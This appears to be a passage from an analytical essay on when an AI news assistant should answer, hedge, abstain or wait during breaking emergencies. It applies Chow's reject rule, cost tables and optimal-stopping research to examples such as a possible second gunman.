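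Consider 100 invented questions, again with a cost of 10 for an error and 2 for silence:

| Stated confidence | Questions | Right answers | Cost if the model answers | Cost if it abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 40 | 34 (85%) | 60 | 80 |
| 0.85 | 40 | 26 (65%) | 140 | 80 |
| 0.70 | 20 | 10 (50%) | 100 | 40 |

With the threshold at 0.80, the model answers the first two groups and abstains on the third. Its scores imply eight errors and a total loss of 120, but it makes 20 errors, for a total loss of 240. Abstaining on all 100 questions would have given a loss of 200, so relying on the scores was worse than never answering.

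Raising the threshold to 0.90 reduces the loss to 180, the lowest any threshold gives here. The developer can find that threshold from graded answers without correcting the scores, because the model ranks the three groups correctly. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method also depends on the order of the scores, not their values. Tuning the threshold helps much less if the order is wrong too. Suppose the model is right on 65% of the answers scored 0.95 and on 85% of those scored 0.85. The best threshold is then so high that the model declines every question, for a loss of 200, although answering only the middle group would still give a loss of 180.

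Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, showed that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors. They proposed a separate threshold for each class. A news assistant could have one threshold for casualty figures and another for the names of suspects, if it tends to be more overconfident about names. But setting each threshold requires graded answers of that type, and there may not be many after only a few attacks.

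Charoenphakdee and colleagues train classifiers to decide only whether an answer's probability of being right is above the threshold, without estimating the exact probability. If abstaining is a fifth as bad as an error, the threshold is 0.8, so answers with probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 are treated the same. This task is easier than estimating exact probabilities, but it builds that ratio into the training, so a developer who wanted a different threshold an hour later would need another classifier.

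### Costs that differ by question

The derivation of Chow's rule allows penalties to differ between questions. Cheng and colleagues write the rule with a penalty for silence that depends on the case, so each question has its own threshold. If the penalty is 4 for a wrong answer about the weapon and 2 for silence, the threshold is 0.5. If the penalty is 20 for a wrong answer about which hospital took the wounded and 3 for silence, the threshold is 0.85. A single threshold would be too strict for the weapon question or too lenient for the hospital question.

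The penalty can also depend on which wrong answer the assistant gives. Let *q* be the probability that a second gunman is at large. Suppose that the penalty is 40 for a wrong "no", 5 for a wrong "yes" and 2 for abstaining. Saying "no" has an expected penalty of 40*q*, so it is better than abstaining only when *q* is below 2/40, or 5%. Saying "yes" has an expected penalty of 5(1 − *q*), so it is better than abstaining only when *q* is above 60%. The assistant should abstain when *q* is between 5% and 60%.

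With these penalties for wrong answers, an assistant would need 95% confidence to say "no" but only 60% to say "yes". Its confidence in "no" was 80%, so it should decline to answer. A threshold on confidence alone would apply the same standard to both answers. By the earlier calculation for rumours, a few hours without confirmation could raise its confidence in "no" towards 95%, even if the penalties stayed the same.

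*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) found that a single limit on abstentions can lead a classifier to abstain much more often on rare cases than on common ones. In a data set on abalone, a kind of shellfish, only 8% of cases were positive. A method with an overall abstention limit of 10% abstained on 30% of the positive cases and 8% of the negative ones. When the researchers weighted a missed positive twice as heavily as a false alarm, the method abstained on 11% of the positive cases. Their own method, meant for developers who don't know how to weight the two errors, sets a separate limit for each class. With both limits at 10%, it abstained on 9% of the positive cases and 10% of the negative ones.

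Attacks with a second gunman are even rarer than the positive cases in that data set. An assistant could answer the second-gunman question after 95% of attacks and still abstain after most of the attacks that involved a second gunman. Abstaining in those cases would be better than wrongly answering "no", but the problem would not be visible in the overall coverage.

### The same rule as an exam score

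Developers of language models usually encounter these penalties in benchmark scoring. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". On those nine, a model that guesses whenever it is unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty. Searching the web doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still has a higher expected score than abstaining when the search doesn't settle the question.

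Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target, *t*, in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The expected score of an answer with probability *p* of being right is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) · *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. The penalty is 1 point at a target of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9. (The paper prints 2 points for 0.75, but its formula gives 3.)

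This is Chow's rule with points in place of costs. At a target of 0.8, a wrong answer loses 4 points, so in terms of costs a right answer is −1, silence is 0 and an error is 4. Adding 1 to each cost and then doubling gives 0, 2 and 10, the costs in the first example, without changing which option has the lowest expected cost. For any target *t* below 1, adding 1 makes silence cost 1 and an error cost 1/(1 − *t*), so Chow's threshold is 1 − (1 − *t*) = *t*. Guan and colleagues give a general formula that also allows right answers to have a cost, *C*<sub>r</sub>. In the notation above, the threshold is 1 − (*C*<sub>s</sub> − *C*<sub>r</sub>)/(*C*<sub>e</sub> − *C*<sub>r</sub>). Ordinary right-or-wrong grading corresponds to a target of zero, where silence costs as much as an error.

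The choice of target can reverse the ranking of two assistants. Suppose both produce the ten answers about last year's attack, but one gives all ten and the other gives only the five that score at least 0.90.

| Confidence target | Penalty for an error | Score of the assistant that always answers | Score of the cautious assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8 | 5 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
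| 0.90 | 9 | −10 | 5 |

Neither assistant can be best under every scoring scheme if the instructions leave out the penalty. When the instructions state it, a single model could be best at every target by adjusting how often it answers, an ability Kalai and colleagues call "behavioral calibration". Testers can check for it by comparing accuracy and error rates at different targets, without asking the model for a confidence score.

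The small open models that Moon tested would fail such a check, since their abstention rate barely changed with the stated threshold. Training with such scores doesn't always fix this. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that one earlier method, which put the target in the prompt, failed to teach models to behave differently at different targets.

Kalai and colleagues would ideally match the penalty to an error's real-world harm. They consider this impractical for benchmarks, because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users, so they accept targets that are somewhat arbitrary or even random. That is reasonable for testing whether a model can follow a target, but an arbitrary target could decide whether the woman near the market gets an answer.

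## What a wrong answer, silence and a hedged answer cost

To use Chow's rule, a developer has to judge how bad silence is compared with an error. There is no agreed figure for breaking news. The 10 and 2 in the examples above were chosen for convenience, and a developer who wanted to defend them would have to start with what errors and silences have done in real emergencies.

### Harm from wrong answers

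When an assistant names the wrong suspect after an attack, it harms a third party. After the killing of Charlie Kirk in September 2025, CBS News found 10 posts in which Grok misidentified the suspect before officials had released his name. Grok eventually posted a correction, but X users were already circulating the wrong person's name and face. Google's AI Overview, a summary that sometimes appears above search results, described the last person to ask Kirk a question as the person the FBI was looking for. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1205* records that Perplexity and Grok reportedly named an uninvolved Utah Democrat as the suspect.

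These accounts count errors but omit what happened to the people named. Some information on this comes from a case in Minneapolis, where a masked immigration agent shot a woman dead in January 2026. X users asked Grok to remove the mask in images from a bystander's video, and Grok invented a face. *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent* (Tuquero, 2026) reports that other posts named a Missouri gun-shop owner as the agent. He resembles the face in the images and says he has never been to Minnesota. Meta removed his personal Facebook account and quickly rejected his appeal. It is hard to say how much of this Grok caused, because it is unclear who first posted the images and whether the resemblance led people to name him.

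The other error people fear most is a false all-clear. In July 2025 a magnitude 8.8 earthquake struck off Russia's Pacific coast, and the authorities issued a tsunami warning for Hawaii at 2:43 p.m. Grok told users that the warning centre had cancelled it at 3:23 p.m. and that "Hawaii is safe", according to The Star's *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information* (2025). But the warning stayed in force until after 10:30 p.m., and the waves arrived in the evening. Four minutes after one of the false posts, Grok correctly told another user that evacuations were under way.

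The tsunami did no major damage, so Grok's all-clear may have hurt nobody. But the threshold has to reflect the harm expected at the moment of answering, rather than the injuries that followed, because nobody on the islands knew then how big the waves would be. If one such warning in fifty came before a deadly wave, each false all-clear should count as a fiftieth of the deaths it would cause in that case.

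Even after a disaster, the death count used in such a calculation can be wrong. Survey teams in Chile were told at a briefing that the tsunami had caused most of the deaths. The Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group later corrected this in its *Chile post tsunami survey blog*, attributing only about a third of the roughly 550 deaths to the tsunami and the rest to the shaking.

### Harm from silence

Nobody keeps a database of people whom an assistant failed to warn, so the best evidence on the effects of silence comes from inquiries into police forces and other public bodies that withheld information.

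On 18 and 19 April 2020, a gunman driving a replica police car killed 22 people in Nova Scotia over 13 hours. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) gave updates only through Twitter, starting at 11:32 p.m., Global News reported. They did not clearly describe the car until 10:17 the next morning, near the end of the attack, according to CTV News' *RCMP claims that emergency alerts cause public panic are unfounded*. The RCMP never used Alert Ready, Canada's system for sending warnings to phones, radio and television. The public inquiry called it "the best available tool to warn the Nova Scotia public", according to CTV News' *'Nova Scotians' sense of safety was rocked'*. Relatives of the victims said an earlier warning could have saved lives.

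The RCMP had argued that an alert might cause panic and swamp the emergency lines. The worry about emergency lines had some basis. Public Safety Canada's *Nova Scotia Shooting Incident* (2020) records that an alert about another possible gunman, sent after the killings, brought a large influx of 911 calls. Several participants in an inquiry roundtable rejected the worry about panic, provided that an alert tells people clearly what to do. So even a true warning can do harm, and its wording affects how much.

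An assistant's silence differs from the RCMP's because the police knew about the car and could have told everyone, while an assistant knows only what somebody has already published. In Nova Scotia, an assistant that searched Twitter could have passed the police updates to people who never looked there. Its silence would have been harmful because good information existed but few people saw it. When no good information exists, an assistant that declines to answer withholds very little.

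Silence can also leave room for false claims to spread, as it did before the riots that followed the Southport murders. In July 2024 an attacker stabbed three children to death at a dance party in the English town, and false claims about his identity helped to set off days of violent disorder. Parliament's Home Affairs Committee concluded in *Police response to the 2024 summer disorder* (2025) that legal restrictions on what police may reveal about a case had left an "information vacuum" in which false claims spread, according to The Independent (2025). Rowe writes in *Report on police response to summer riots* that the police inspectorate also told forces to "fill the information void with the truth".

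This is a judgement about causes, and nobody can rerun that week with fuller police statements to test it. The vacuum argument also supports abstaining as much as answering, because it supports speaking only when the speaker has something true to say. An assistant with only the false claims to go on would have done more harm by repeating them than by declining to answer.

Evidence is missing on what people do after an assistant declines to answer. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) reports that about 10% of Americans get news from chatbots at least sometimes. Roughly half of them say they have seen information there that they believed was inaccurate, and about a third struggle to tell true from false. The Star's *False AI 'fact-checks' stir online chaos after Kirk assassination* (2025) describes social media users turning to chatbots for reliable updates amid widespread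 misinformation after Kirk's death. If people come to an assistant from a feed full of rumours, an abstention probably sends many of them back to that feed.

### Whether false alarms wear out trust

An error may also do harm later, if people who received a bad warning ignore the next one. Hazard researchers call this the cry-wolf effect and have studied it most closely for American tornado warnings. About three quarters of those warnings were false alarms over one five-year period.

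Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornado casualties from 1986 to 2004 across places with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings that no tornado followed). In their regression, a ratio one standard deviation higher was associated with 12–29% more expected deaths and 14–32% more expected injuries.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed residents of the south-eastern United States and found that the actual false-alarm ratio in a person's county did not predict whether that person took protective action. Residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. Oddly, people who perceived more false alarms were more likely to take shelter.

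Both results can be right. A regression on casualties measures what happened to people, but places with many false alarms may differ in other ways that also make tornadoes deadlier. A survey relies on what people say they do. An experiment avoids both problems but is less realistic. Insurance Journal's *How 'Crying Wolf' in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes one in which participants decided whether to salt roads before a possible frost, with advice from a decision aid. One version recommended salting 45 times and was wrong 29 times (64%). Another recommended it 56 times and was wrong 38 times (68%). Participants with the second version trusted the warnings less and followed the advice less often. The researchers called the effect moderate, even though the error rates differed by only four percentage points.

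The studies suggest that some loss of trust is likely but don't establish how large it would be. An assistant risks losing trust more through alarming answers than through answers in general. Almost all attacks have a single attacker, so an assistant that warned of a possible second gunman every time would have a false-alarm ratio of about 98%, far worse than the tornado forecasters'. Explaining mistakes may limit the damage. *False alarms and near misses* (2023), from the UCL Warning Research Centre, advises agencies that transparency can reduce scepticism and strengthen trust in both the message and its source.

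### Putting numbers on the two costs

One way to estimate the cost of silence is to ask what the person will read instead. Suppose the woman near the market gets no answer from the assistant and believes the next source she finds. If that source misleads her with probability *e*, and being misled costs *C*<sub>e</sub> wherever it happens, then silence costs

*C*<sub>s</sub> = *e* · *C*<sub>e</sub>.

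Putting this into Chow's formula gives a threshold of 1 − *e*. The assistant should answer when it is at least as likely to be right as the source she would otherwise use. The error rates here are invented, and a wrong answer again costs 10:

| What she reads next | Chance that it misleads her | Cost of silence | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police emergency page | 2% | 0.2 | 0.98 |
| Local television station | 20% | 2 | 0.80 |
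| Widely shared posts | 40% | 4 | 0.60 |

If the extra search also takes up her time, and that counts as a loss of 1 on the same scale, each threshold falls by 0.10. The calculation has to use the source's error rate for her question rather than its average, because the television station probably also makes more errors than usual on questions that leave the assistant unsure.

The developer has some control over how much harm silence does. An abstention that links to the police page does much less harm than a bare "I can't help with that". The harm from a blanket refusal, such as Meta's in 2024 after the attempt on Donald Trump's life, therefore depends on where users go next.

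A second method is to work backwards from the decisions of experienced forecasters. Let *M* be the harm of missing a tornado, *F* the harm of a false alarm, and *q* the chance of a tornado. Warning is worthwhile if *q* · *M* is at least (1 − *q*) · *F*. If 26% of warnings come true, forecasters must sometimes warn when the chance is 26% or lower. They are then treating a missed tornado as at least 0.74/0.26 times as harmful as a false alarm, or nearly three times. For the question about a second gunman, the penalty for a wrong "no" was eight times the penalty for a wrong "yes" (40 against 5).

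Such a ratio records what forecasters did, which may not have been best. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, the National Weather Service came to believe after the deadly tornadoes of 2011 that a high false-alarm ratio leads to deaths, and forecasters have since missed more storms. The service changed its view of the right balance between false alarms and missed storms even with decades of checked forecasts, so a developer of news assistants should not expect to find the right balance quickly.

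Counting errors isn't enough to measure the harm they cause. In five months of tests, Full Fact identified 39 major chatbot errors, including most models' claim that an AI-generated picture of a broken aircraft window was real. Calculating an error rate would also require the number of questions asked, and estimating the harm would require knowing who believed the answers. Asking users what they prefer can miss harm to other people. Someone curious about a suspect's name may want a guess, even though a wrong guess would harm the person named.

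Guan and colleagues' method works without known penalties for errors and abstentions, but they needed penalties to compare two classifiers. They drew 1,000 random sets from ranges such as 0 to 50 for an error and 0 to 30 for an abstention. A developer could also try a range of penalties to see how much the decision depends on them. If the penalty is 10 for an error and between 1 and 4 for silence, the threshold lies between 0.90 and 0.60. The assistant can then assert an answer at 0.95 confidence and withhold one at 0.50 whichever penalty in that range is used. For the "no" about a second gunman, at 0.80, the decision depends on the exact penalty for silence.

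### Hedging as a third action

Answers in that range are good candidates for hedging. A hedged answer can attribute a claim, give the time of the latest information or be less specific than the user requested. The hedged answer to the woman near the market did the first two, giving the police statement with its time and the television station's report of a search.

Both parts of that hedge are true whether or not a second gunman exists. Its cost still depends on the underlying claim, because she may act on the impression it leaves. Call a hedge right if it leans towards the truth and wrong if it leans away. Let a right hedge cost 1, because it helps her less than a plain answer would, and a wrong hedge cost 4:

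| Action | Cost if the claim is right | Cost if the claim is wrong | Expected cost at confidence *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assert | 0 | 10 | 10 − 10*p* |
| Hedge | 1 | 4 | 4 − 3*p* |
| Stay silent | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Hedging has a lower average cost than silence when 4 − 3*p* < 2, which means *p* is above 2/3 (about 0.67). Asserting has a lower average cost than hedging when 10 − 10*p* < 4 − 3*p*, which means *p* is above 6/7 (about 0.86). The assistant should therefore stay silent below 0.67, hedge between 0.67 and 0.86, and assert above 0.86. Chow's single threshold of 0.80 falls within the hedging range. At 0.80, asserting and staying silent both have an average cost of 2, while hedging has an average cost of 1.6.

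With other costs, let *h*<sub>r</sub> and *h*<sub>w</sub> be the costs of a right and a wrong hedge. The thresholds are then

lower: (*h*<sub>w</sub> − *C*<sub>s</sub>) / (*h*<sub>w</sub> − *h*<sub>r</sub>)

upper: (*C*<sub>e</sub> − *h*<sub>w</sub>) / (*C*<sub>e</sub> − *h*<sub>w</sub> + *h*<sub>r</sub>).

These formulas assume that a correct hedged answer costs less than silence, and that a wrong hedged answer costs more than silence but less than a wrong assertion. If the lower threshold is above the upper one, hedging is never the best choice.

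The gain from hedging is modest. On the ten questions about last year's attack, the assistant would assert the five answers scoring 0.90 or more, hedge the three scoring 0.80 or 0.70, and decline the other two. If the scores were calibrated, the average cost would be 13.1, against 14 for the best policy without hedges. On the actual answers, the cost is 10, the same as asserting only above 0.90. The wrong answer about the weapon would become a wrong hedge, and the right answers about the second gunman and the number of deaths would also be hedged.

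Even this gain depends on how people respond to a hedge. Suppose a quarter of readers take it as a plain assertion and the rest ignore it. A wrong hedge would still cost 4 on average, as in the table, but a right one would cost 1.5 instead of 1. Hedging would then never be better than the best of the other two actions, because it would only divide readers between them. The table's figure of 1 assumes that a hedge lets some people do something between acting on the claim and ignoring it. The woman could stay indoors for now, ring the person she was going to meet, and look again at half past two.

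Some systems can ask the user a question instead of hedging. Baidya (2026), in *PassiveQA*, trained a language model with 7 billion parameters to choose between answering, abstaining and asking for missing details. In Baidya's example, someone asks about redundancy pay, which requires two years' service, and the system confidently says yes without finding out that this person has worked for only fourteen months. The system should ask when the user can supply the missing details and abstain when no reply could help. Baidya gives no numerical values but describes a high penalty for an invented answer, a moderate penalty for an extra question and abstention as a "safe floor".

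On 5,218 test questions, the trained system abstained on 58.1% of those where it should have, up from 13.3% before this training. The rate of invented answers fell from 42.7% to 33.8%, which is still far too high for emergencies. Improving the retrieval pipeline without this training raised the rate to 51.7%.

After an attack, a clarifying question is useful if the user asks "Is my street closed?" and the assistant doesn't know which street they mean. It doesn't help with the woman's question about the second gunman, since she knows less than the police. Baidya's framework treats disagreement among the retrieved passages as a reason to ask for clarification, because the question may be ambiguous. During a breaking event, passages often disagree because the facts are unsettled, and a clearer question will not change that. An assistant for live news would need to distinguish ambiguous questions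 from unsettled facts, and hedge or abstain when the facts are unsettled.

### How readers respond to uncertainty

Experiments suggest that people notice hedges and at least partly adjust to them. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, had 404 participants answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers opened with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with them less often and got more questions right, apparently because fewer people followed wrong answers, although some still did. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

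Admitting doubt may reduce users' trust less than developers might fear. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this for news and statistics in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. In five experiments with 5,780 people in total, including one on the BBC News website, they presented figures with no uncertainty, a numerical range or a verbal caution. Readers recognised the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the caution was in words. For a death toll, "between 280 and 330" may therefore be a better hedge than "about 300, though this is uncertain".

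Neither experiment put people in danger or gave them a fact that might change within the hour. A frightened person may read a hedge less carefully than a volunteer does. The results make it plausible that a wrong hedged answer does less harm than a wrong assertion, but they don't show that the ratio is 4 to 10.

### Whether hedges spread rumours anyway

Critics of hedging can argue that a claim still influences readers when it is prefaced with "unconfirmed reports say." *Incrimination Through Innuendo* (Wegner, Wenzlaff and colleagues, 1981) supports them. People who read a headline questioning whether a political candidate had done something disreputable formed an impression nearly as bad as those who read it stated as fact. Readers who pass the claim on may also drop the qualifier.

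This objection raises the value for a wrong hedge in the cost table. If it rises from 4 to 5, the range of confidence in which the assistant should hedge shrinks to between 0.75 and 0.83. At 6 the range disappears, and the assistant is back to Chow's choice between answering and declining. So the objection succeeds if a wrong hedge does at least 60% of the harm of a wrong assertion, with the other costs unchanged.

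It probably does succeed for suspects' names. Suppose that wrongly asserting a name carries a penalty of 50 and a hedge that repeats the wrong name carries a penalty of 25. Hedging is then best only when confidence is between about 0.958 and 0.962, a range too narrow for any real confidence score to identify reliably. An assistant should therefore either state a suspect's name or leave it out, and should not hedge with "Some posts name this man, but police have not confirmed it." It can still answer the question without repeating a name by saying that police have named nobody and that the names going round are unconfirmed.

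The second-gunman rumour is different because it accuses no identifiable person and the woman had probably heard it before she asked. Declining to discuss it would not remove it from her feed. A hedged answer would tell her that police say one suspect is dead and that the search story comes from a single station, and it would go only to her. Grok's replies on X are public, so a hedge there can reach people who had not heard the rumour. The same wording should therefore carry a higher penalty on X than in a private chat.

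A hedge also becomes misinformation once the fact is settled. CBS News found Grok posts that said reports of Kirk's death "remain conflicting" even though officials had already confirmed it. Such a reply can do much more harm than the penalty of 1 that the table assigns to hedging a true claim. Including the time in a hedge helps someone who later reads it in a screenshot, but the assistant still has to check for newer reports before repeating it.

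## Thresholds that change as an event unfolds

Chow's rule still works when costs change from hour to hour, but the developer has to recalculate the threshold. If *C*<sub>e</sub>(*t*) and *C*<sub>s</sub>(*t*) are the costs of an error and of silence *t* hours into an event, the threshold at that moment is

θ(*t*) = 1 − *C*<sub>s</sub>(*t*)/*C*<sub>e</sub>(*t*).

As an event unfolds, the assistant's confidence changes with the evidence, including a lack of new reports, while the threshold changes with what people stand to lose. A developer who both lowers the confidence score and raises the threshold because a question is dangerous counts the danger twice.

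### The same question from two people

At two o'clock on the day of the market attack, the assistant's confidence that there is no second gunman is 0.80. If nobody confirms the report of a search, the earlier calculation for unresolved rumours raises that to 0.88 after two hours, 0.95 after five and 0.99 after ten.

A man in another country asks about the second gunman out of curiosity. Suppose a wrong answer does him 2 units of harm and no answer does him 0.2, at any hour. The threshold for answering him is then 0.90 all day, so the assistant declines at hours 0 and 2. It answers "no" at hours 5 and 10 only because its confidence has risen. If 30% of rumours never settle, its confidence reaches only 0.89 at hour 5, and he gets no answer until about midnight.

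The possible harms to the woman who lives four streets from the market also change during the day. The assistant could tell her "no", warn her to act as if there may be a second gunman, or stay silent. Suppose a needless warning does her 5 units of harm at any hour. A wrong "no" does 40 at first and less by midnight, when a gunman who had escaped would probably be far from her street. Silence does 4.5 at two o'clock, because she would have to rely on rumours, and less once the police publish regular updates.

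| Hour | Chance of a second gunman | Cost of silence | Cost of a wrong "no" | Threshold for a warning | Threshold for "no" | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 4.5 | 40 | 0.10 | 0.89 | warning |
| 2 | 12% | 4 | 40 | 0.20 | 0.90 | none |
| 5 | 5% | 2 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.90 | "no" |
| 10 | 1% | 1 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.90 | "no" |

The threshold for a warning starts very low because a needless warning is hardly worse than silence. It rises as the user finds other ways to learn what is happening. The threshold for answering "no" barely moves because it depends only on the ratio between the harm of silence and the harm of a wrong "no", and both shrink at about the same rate.

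These results depend heavily on the penalty for silence. At the earlier value of 2, the assistant would have declined to answer her at two o'clock. If its scores are calibrated, four in five warnings given at 20% will be false alarms, so the wording should reflect that. "Police have not ruled out a second gunman, so stay indoors for now" is honest at 20%, but "yes, there is a second gunman" is not.

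The man and the woman may type the same question, and the assistant may not know which of them is in danger. It could give the evidence, say how uncertain it is, and let each person weigh how bad each mistake would be for them. If the woman is deciding whether to go out, she should stay in whenever the chance of a second gunman is above 5/(5 + 40), or about 11%. At hour 2 the chance is 12%, so a hedged answer would still help her decide, although neither a plain "no" nor a warning passes its threshold.

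The threshold for naming a suspect should be high from the start. If a wrong name does 50 units of harm and silence does 2, the threshold is 0.96. Few people need the name to stay safe, and even if silence did 8 units of harm, the threshold would still be 0.84. It could fall further when police ask the public to look out for a named fugitive, but by then the assistant would have an official source and much higher confidence.

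Language models don't reliably separate how likely an event is from how costly an error would be. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) tested six small models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. They first asked for the probability of an event, such as a student dropping out, from the evidence alone. Then they gave the same evidence with the costs of the two errors and asked for a decision, such as whether to offer the student support. If unnecessary support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, the model should recommend support whenever the dropout probability is above 9%.

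Before training, the models often acted against their own stated probabilities, and they changed those probabilities once they saw the costs. Fine-tuning made them much more consistent, including on subjects they had not trained on. Yamin and colleagues also removed one or both costs from some questions. The right response was then to give a probability, name what was missing and make no decision. For five of the six models, a pair of fine-tuned models worked best, with one checking whether both costs were given and the other deciding.

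This is direct evidence about thresholds that change with stated costs, but the cases came from data tables on subjects such as finance and medicine, not from live news, and the costs stayed fixed during each case. Earlier evaluations found frontier models fairly coherent, so the failure may matter most for developers who run small models.

### What waiting is worth

So far the assistant has had to answer or decline at once. If it can send a message later, it can also wait for more information. Deciding when to stop waiting and act is an optimal stopping problem.

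A rumour with a 70% chance of being true, the average for settled rumours on Twitter, has a 38% chance of settling within two hours, given the delays measured there. The penalties are again 2 for silence and 10 for an error. If the assistant waits two hours and answers only if the rumour has settled, its expected penalty is 0.62 × 2, or 1.24, plus the penalty for the delay. Before counting the delay, that is about 0.76 less than the penalty for silence, so waiting is worthwhile if the delay adds less than about 0.38 an hour.

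Waiting is worthwhile only if the loss from each hour of delay is below a certain limit. This limit falls as the rumour ages, because rumours that settle quickly have already done so. The limit for another two-hour wait is 0.32 an hour at hour 2 and 0.23 at hour 5. An assistant that loses 0.3 for each hour of delay should wait at first but stop waiting by hour 5. If 30% of rumours never settle, the first limit is 0.26 rather than 0.38, and this assistant should not wait.

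Waiting can be useful even if the rumour doesn't settle. The second-gunman report has only an 18% chance of settling within two hours, because it is probably false and false rumours settle slowly. But if it is still unsettled by then, confidence that it is false rises from 0.80 to 0.88, and the expected loss from answering falls from 2 to about 1.2. Averaged over all outcomes, waiting two hours reduces the expected loss to 1, so waiting is worthwhile if the loss from delay is less than 0.5 an hour.

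The assistant still can't expect the news to favour "no". After two hours, there is a 10% chance that someone has confirmed the report, an 8% chance that someone has refuted it, and an 82% chance that it is still open, in which case its probability of being true is 12%. Averaged over these outcomes, the probability is still the original 20%. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), which concerns AI agents that can escalate a problem, proves that the expected future belief always equals the current one. It adds that waiting can still be worthwhile, because new evidence may change the best decision.

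The best policy comes from working backwards. At the last moment the assistant can only answer or decline, so its lowest expected cost is easy to calculate. One step earlier, it compares the costs of answering and declining with

cost of one more step + expected lowest cost at the next step,

and so on back to the present. *Congestion-Aware Adaptive Routing for LLM Classification* (2026) applies this approach to a system that can pay to consult another model before choosing between two labels. The best policy has two cut-offs. The system should stop when the evidence strongly favours either label, and may continue only in between. Raising the price of a consultation can only widen the range in which it should stop. A simple case follows: if the expected loss from answering now is 0.5 and the next hour of waiting costs 0.5 or more, no news could make the wait worthwhile.

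*When Evidence is Sparse* (2026), on early alerts in dialogues and agent runs, proves a similar result without assuming two cut-offs. A larger penalty for delay makes the best stopping time earlier or leaves it unchanged. The theorem describes an ideal policy, but a real assistant would have to estimate how much it will learn by waiting.

There is some evidence that a model can judge when more computation would help it. *Catch Your Breath* (2025) trained a language model that could respond "don't know" to get another processing step. The model was more likely to do so when the extra step would improve its accuracy, but the correlations were only 0.38, 0.16 and 0.27 at the first three steps, and penalising delay hardly improved them. Predicting whether waiting will bring new information, such as a police press conference, is a different skill.

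Waiting helps only users who see the later answer. If the woman never comes back to the chat, an answer at four o'clock has no value to her, and the assistant must again choose between answering and declining at two. If half of all users see the later answer, the first limit falls from 0.38 to 0.19 an hour. The assistant can say "Ask me again at four", but then someone who may be frightened or busy has to come back.

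### Early classification

Engineers studied this kind of waiting long before AI assistants existed. In a hospital or a power-grid control room, measurements arrive one after another, and someone has to identify the illness or fault before the record is complete. Researchers call this early classification of time series. Achenchabe, Bondu and colleagues (2020), in *Early Classification of Time Series Cost-based Optimization Criterion and Algorithms*, add the expected penalty for a wrong classification to a penalty for delay that grows with time, then look for the moment when the total is lowest.

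The same calculation applies to the second-gunman question. Suppose the assistant chooses a time to answer. If the report has been settled by then, the assistant gives the settled fact. Otherwise, it says "no". An error carries a penalty of 10, and the table shows the expected total penalty for three different hourly delay penalties.

| Time of answer | Delay costs 0.1 an hour | Delay costs 0.3 an hour | Delay costs 1 an hour |
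|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Hour 2 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Hour 5 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.4 |
| Hour 10 | 1.1 | 3.1 | 10.1 |

The best of these times is hour 5 for a patient user, hour 2 for a less patient one and hour 0 for someone who has to act at once. A system that follows Achenchabe and colleagues repeats the calculation whenever a measurement arrives and answers when the best time is now. It estimates future errors from complete past records. One version groups these records by the classifier's confidence at each moment and tracks how often they move from one confidence level to another. A developer applying this method to news would need the full histories of many past claims, with the assistant's confidence at every hour.

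In simpler systems, the trigger, which is the component that decides when to answer, uses only current information. The simplest trigger is a confidence threshold. Another, the Stopping Rule, computes a weighted sum of the top answer's probability, its lead over the runner-up and the share of the record seen so far, using learned weights, and answers when the sum is above zero. With weights of −0.8, 1 and 0.4, for example, the confidence threshold for a yes-or-no answer falls as the deadline approaches, from 0.83 at the start to 0.67 halfway through and 0.50 at the end.

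*Early Classification of Time Series* (Renault, Bondu and colleagues, 2024) compared eleven such methods, including the simple threshold, using the same underlying classifier. The simple threshold was one of the four best on 77 datasets when all errors carried the same penalty and the penalty for delay rose steadily. The researchers then ran a test on 34 datasets in which they penalized a missed anomaly 100 times as heavily as a false alarm and let the penalty for delay grow exponentially. The method of Achenchabe and colleagues did best overall in that test, while the simple threshold fell out of the top group but did surprisingly well.

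The second test favored the simple threshold because the penalty for delay rose sharply only after about 60% of the record, by which time the classifier was usually confident enough to have answered. In an attack, delay may do the most harm in the first minutes, when the evidence is weakest. We can therefore infer little about how a fixed threshold would perform during a shooting from a good result on these datasets.

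Learned triggers show a similar pattern. In *Alert*, Renault, Bondu and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards, to decide when to answer. On 30 datasets, their best version had the best average rank in most settings with unequal penalties for errors and exponential penalties for delay. With equal error penalties and steady delay penalties, it did not differ significantly from existing methods. A developer probably gains little from a complicated trigger unless the penalties are uneven, as they are in emergencies.

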